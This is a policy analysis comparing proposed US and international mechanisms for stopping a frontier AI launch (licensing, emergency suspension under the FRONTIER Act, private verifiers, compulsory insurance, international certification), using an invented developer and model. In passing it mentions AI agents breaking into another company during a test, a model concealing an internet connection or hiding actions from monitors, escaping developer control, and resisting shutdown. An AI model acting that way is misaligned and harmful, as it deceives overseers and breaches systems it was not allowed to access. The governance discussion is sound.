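Publicity can influence a launch more if it comes before customers sign their contracts. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault in Heron that would take Larkfield a month and $400 million to fix. If the evaluator is going to publish before customers sign, Larkfield expects to lose $500 million in sales, so it fixes the fault before launching. If the evaluator is going to publish 25 days after launch, as AISI did with Astra, most customers will already have signed and Larkfield expects to lose only $200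 million, so it launches with the fault.

Evaluators would have more influence, though not a veto, if they published their findings before launch. But *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it protects the public much less if the developer can launch the model while the evaluator waits.

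## Who else could be given power to stop a release?

Outside evaluators can embarrass a developer but cannot stop it from launching a model. Five kinds of proposal would give at least some of that power to a licensing agency, an official with emergency powers, private verifiers, insurers or an international body. In the United States, nearly all of these are still bills or outlines.

An invented case makes them easier to compare. Three weeks before Heron's launch, Larkfield's own tests show that the model can break into a power company's network and keep it shut down for days. The safety team thinks one such attack could do more than $1 billion in damage and wants another month to improve the safeguards. A rival is a month behind with a model that can probably do the same. As before, waiting alone would cost Larkfield $400 million and avoid $1 billion of harm on average. If its rivals waited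 too, the delay would cost Larkfield $80 million.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing law, Larkfield could not launch Heron until an agency agreed. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, several of whom worked for frontier developers, made an influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous skills can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and that the skills soon spread to other models. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register with and report to the government, and enforcement that could extend to licences to deploy or even train a model.

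The closest live bill, the American AI Security Act, would make federal review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before release, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could launch without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

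To keep its launch date, Larkfield would have submitted Heron 30 days ahead, so the NSA is nine days into its review when the bad result arrives. If the agency takes its extra 30 days, Heron launches a month late. The rival submits its own model on the day Heron was due to launch. If the NSA clears that model within 30 days, both companies launch on the same day, but if the rival needs the same fixes, Larkfield probably keeps its lead. Larkfield could sue over an unreasonable recommendation, but a court is unlikely to rule within the month.

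Drug approval is similar because a company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, and can't sell it until the regulator agrees. But the US Food and Drug Administration normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for a priority drug, while developers hold the lead in AI for less than four months on average. Any harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, so a trial on patients can measure it. Heron's victims would be people other than its users, and no trial can include all the attackers who might use it.

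Regulators may not know enough to judge a frontier model, especially its biological risks. This is less of a concern in Heron's case, since few organisations know more about breaking into networks than the NSA. Fees would help fund the expertise, as they do in drug approval. A $10 million fee for one review would equal the annual budget of the US government's civilian testing centre, and Larkfield loses more than that from a day's delay.

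The same fee could ruin a start-up, so critics say licensing protects established companies. Setting a high computing threshold avoids most of this problem, because a company that can afford that much computing can also afford the fee. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the Energy Department to evaluate systems before deployment, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

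The objection is much stronger against Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress itself would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business. The companies with the most lobbyists would have a clear advantage.

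### Emergency power to suspend a model

Under an emergency power, Larkfield can launch unless an official steps in. The most detailed version of this power is in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

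The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm threshold is much the same as in the state disclosure laws, for example more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The process has several steps:

- The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time.
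- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of that request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding.
- The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Before then, it can only go to court with a constitutional claim.

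Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

The secretary could therefore stop Heron on the day of the test result, but might not learn of the result that day. A worrying test is not a "critical safety incident" under the bill, so Larkfield would not have to report it within 72 hours. Larkfield would have to summarise the risks from internal use every three months or so and publish its risk assessments by launch day. Unless a summary was due, the secretary would probably need a tip from an employee or an outside verifier.

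The bill defines "imminent" to include "impending", and Heron's launch has a date. That would weaken the argument Larkfield would make, that no catastrophe is imminent while Heron sits behind safeguards on Larkfield's own servers. A provisional order that reached Larkfield three days after the test could delay the launch by almost four weeks. A narrower order could, for example, let Larkfield sell Heron without its cyber functions until a better classifier was ready. An order would not cover the rival's model unless the rival had trained it largely on Heron's outputs.

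These procedures would fix much of what went wrong when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, say what would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make this process the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

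A developer could still spend 45 days under an order that no judge had reviewed. The secretary, a political appointee, could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment and would not have to follow the advice of the department's new under secretary for AI security.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the decision to a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds are high and that the law would apply to Anthropic itself. A judge would protect Larkfield from a vindictive order,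 though judges know even less about AI than the Commerce Department does. Going to court may add little delay, because courts can issue temporary orders within a day or two.

The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not help before Heron's launch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown only after an incident outside structured testing. Such incidents could include a model hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within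 five days. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

If Heron concealed an internet connection while Larkfield's engineers were using the model at work, the secretary could probably act before any customer had it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because it began in a test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company.

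Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors are still working on the text, which will have to specify how the power works and how a developer can appeal.

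Aviation regulators already have a power like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. That order, like one under the FRONTIER Act, took effect without waiting for a court. But the FAA had two crashes and years of design documents to study, and several other countries had already grounded the plane. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether to stop Heron before anything had gone wrong, perhaps without having tested it.

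### Private verifiers under government supervision

A government can also license private firms to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government has to judge the results but doesn't need to master the technology.

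Judging a regulator by outcomes is harder when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. A government can count car crashes and drop a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. But almost every verifier of frontier models, good or bad, will have a record of zero billion-dollar cyberattacks.

The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this model to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can adapt as models change. Fathom, which says it developed the model, makes a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, though it has an obvious interest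 in the bill.

Larkfield is large enough to need a verifier. The verifier would have access to Larkfield's staff, systems and records, and could learn of the test result within days. It could not stop the launch, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order.

If the verifier thought the safeguards were inadequate but the danger was not imminent, the process would be too slow. Suppose it had earlier approved Larkfield's safeguards and now changes its mind. It has seven days to report this to Larkfield and the government. Larkfield then has seven days to reply, and the verifier has seven more to assess the reply. The government must receive the reply and the assessment within 21 days of Larkfield receiving the report. If everyone uses the full time, the process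 ends 28 days after the verifier's finding, a week after Heron launches.

The bill's test for adequate safeguards is also easy to pass. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron's expected benefits are worth $3 billion, and it has a 3% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, or $1.5 billion on average. Heron would pass, even though another month of testing would lower that chance to 1%, preventing $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $400 million. A better test would also weigh the benefits of further precautions against their cost.

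Another problem is that Larkfield would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the licence would be the main penalty.

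A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better answer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the private auditors who measure factories' pollution. Normally each factory picked and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as just under the limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less. The Commerce Department could assign verifiers in the same way, though with only a few developers and verifiers, it would be hard to keep the verifiers from getting too close to the developers. Judgements about Heron would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings.

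The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of delegation. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, including on the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would face less pressure than those employees because they would work for a separate organisation. But they would still have a reason to please Larkfield, which could hire someone else next time.

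California has enacted two related bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest. Neither proposal would have let a verifier or the state stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new verification duties on developers, but a voluntary certificate or a register of auditors might survive because neither imposes such a duty.

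### Compulsory insurance with strict liability

Under strict liability, Larkfield would have to pay for harm that Heron caused even if Larkfield had taken every reasonable precaution. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, which is often the hardest part of an ordinary tort claim. Compulsory insurance would provide money to pay them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for combining strict liability with compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

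Suppose Larkfield cannot launch Heron without insurance. Its insurer asks for the latest test results, and Larkfield hands them over because hiding them could void the policy. The insurer can refuse to cover Heron, which stops the launch, or offer a lower premium if Larkfield waits. Larkfield's only quick way around a refusal is to find another insurer.

Whether Larkfield waits depends on how much cover the law requires. With $5 billion of cover, another month of testing saves the insurer $100 million on average, which isn't enough to make Larkfield wait alone even if the insurer passes on the full saving. The law would have to require $20 billion of cover for the saving to match the $400 million cost of delay. If the rival's insurer also insists on an extra month, $4 billion is enough, though that is more than 13 times the cover OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

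Insurers also have little basis for setting the premium. Even if developers had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, the true chance of one per model could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fair premium for full cover against a $50 billion disaster could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $2.4 billion per model. A cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range or refuse cover, and the insurance requirement would amount to a ban.

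American nuclear law partly solves this with a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a nuclear operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident at any plant costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give Larkfield a financial reason to care about its rival's safeguards. But more than 90 reactors share the nuclear risk, while six AI developers splitting $16 billion would owe about $2.7 billion each. The Act also caps the industry's liability, so operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, which matter most here.

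An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, objects that liability works only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and no one could pay for an existential catastrophe. It concludes that only rules applied beforehand, such as licensing, will work. Weil would address the problem with punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose Heron does minor damage in an attack that had a 1% chance of becoming a $50 billion disaster, and Larkfield could have paid only $5 billion. A court would add $450 million in damages, which is 1% of the $45 billion Larkfield could not have paid. This would make near misses expensive, but a court would struggle to estimate the 1%, and a catastrophe might come without any near misses first.

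Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. The risk of lawsuits would give Larkfield's lawyers another reason to urge delay. But as the firm describes them, the bills create no duty to insure, so nobody outside the company could stop the launch.

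### An international agency or limits on pace

If the rival is in another country, an American order won't stop it from launching there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones and might stop selling them chips.

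In Larkfield's case, this organisation would probably learn of the test result long after the launch, when it next reviewed how the American regulator had handled Heron. Only the American government could stop Heron in time. But if the rival's government let it launch a dangerous model, that country could lose its certificate and the rival could lose its foreign customers. No other design puts this kind of pressure on a foreign rival, although the process, including any appeal, would probably take months or years.

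Aviation offers a good precedent. The FAA checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until Mexico regained its top rating in September 2023. The pressure worked because Mexican airlines needed American routes. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, would be much harder to pressure.

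People often suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspecting data centres would be similar in some ways, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could help enforce a limit on training, but they would be of little use for stopping a launch. Someone can copy Heron's weights and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing for inspectors to notice, as there would be if someone took uranium.

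A country can also refuse to admit inspectors. North Korea refused a special IAEA inspection in 1993, expelled the agency's staff in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency could report North Korea to the UN Security Council but could not make it comply. Certifying countries would reduce the need for foreign inspectors at Larkfield, but the organisation would still depend on national regulators to report honestly.

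Limits on pace could start in one country. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined legislation that might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This rule alone would not delay Heron's sale to customers. If it applied to everyone, Larkfield would have more time to study Heron before building on it, without letting the rival gain ground. A foreign rival not bound by the rule would gain up to 90 days.

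Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Heron meets the second criterion, so whether the ban would cover it could depend on how many criteria a model must meet. The pause would probably hold back Heron and an American rival, but not a rival in China.

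### The same launch under all five designs

| Design | Who learns of the test result? | Who can halt the launch? | How fast? | On what evidence? | What happens to the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (American AI Security Act) | The NSA | The NSA, through its recommendations | Heron stays off the market until the review ends, up to 30 days after the planned launch | The NSA's tests and Larkfield's records | It needs its own review, and may catch up with Larkfield |
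| Emergency suspension (FRONTIER Act) | The secretary of commerce, if someone passes it on | The secretary | The same day | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | It can launch unless it gets its own order |
| Private verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The verifier | Only the secretary, after a referral | Within 72 hours for the referral, then the secretary decides | The verifier's judgement that a catastrophe is imminent | Its own verifier has to reach the same judgement |
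| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover | Days or weeks | An estimate of the likely losses | It needs cover too, but may find a more lenient insurer |
| International certification | The organisation, probably after launch | Only Larkfield's own government | Months or years for pressure from abroad | A review of the national regulator | It may lose foreign customers if its government is lax |

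The FRONTIER Act sensibly combines two of these designs, because the verifier can find the danger and the secretary can act on it. It leaves a gap for smaller frontier developers, which would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own rules but not a verifier to judge whether those rules were good enough. If one of them built a model like Heron, the secretary could stop it but might not know about it.

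The combination would also take time to set up. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the rules for verifiers. Large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so Larkfield might not have one until late 2028. The secretary could use the emergency power from the start, since the bill sets no delay for it.

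### Which proposals could become law?

In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There is no public sign that the House has voted on it. Unless Congress passes these bills by 3 January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The next Congress should be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They still need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. He might be more likely to sign a bill that gives his commerce secretary new powers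 than one that mostly restrains the president. The FRONTIER Act would both give the secretary new powers and restrain the president.

The main dispute is over federal pre-emption of state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter tech regulation, said an earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

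Trahan is rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would please the bill's Democratic critics but could lose the Republican votes it needs. The SAFE AI Act outline has a Republican sponsor and also lets states go further, so at least one Republican already accepts this approach.

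California may act first. On 18 November the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation, which Varona (2026) says are meant to close a federal oversight gap. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature and a new governor would have to turn them into law.

An emergency power in California would matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar the state from requiring developers to get its approval before a launch. On a plain reading, the Act would not clearly block a state emergency order, because the process it sets out is exclusive only for federal officials. Larkfield would argue otherwise, and a court would have to decide whether one state can keep a model from its own residents or from everyone.
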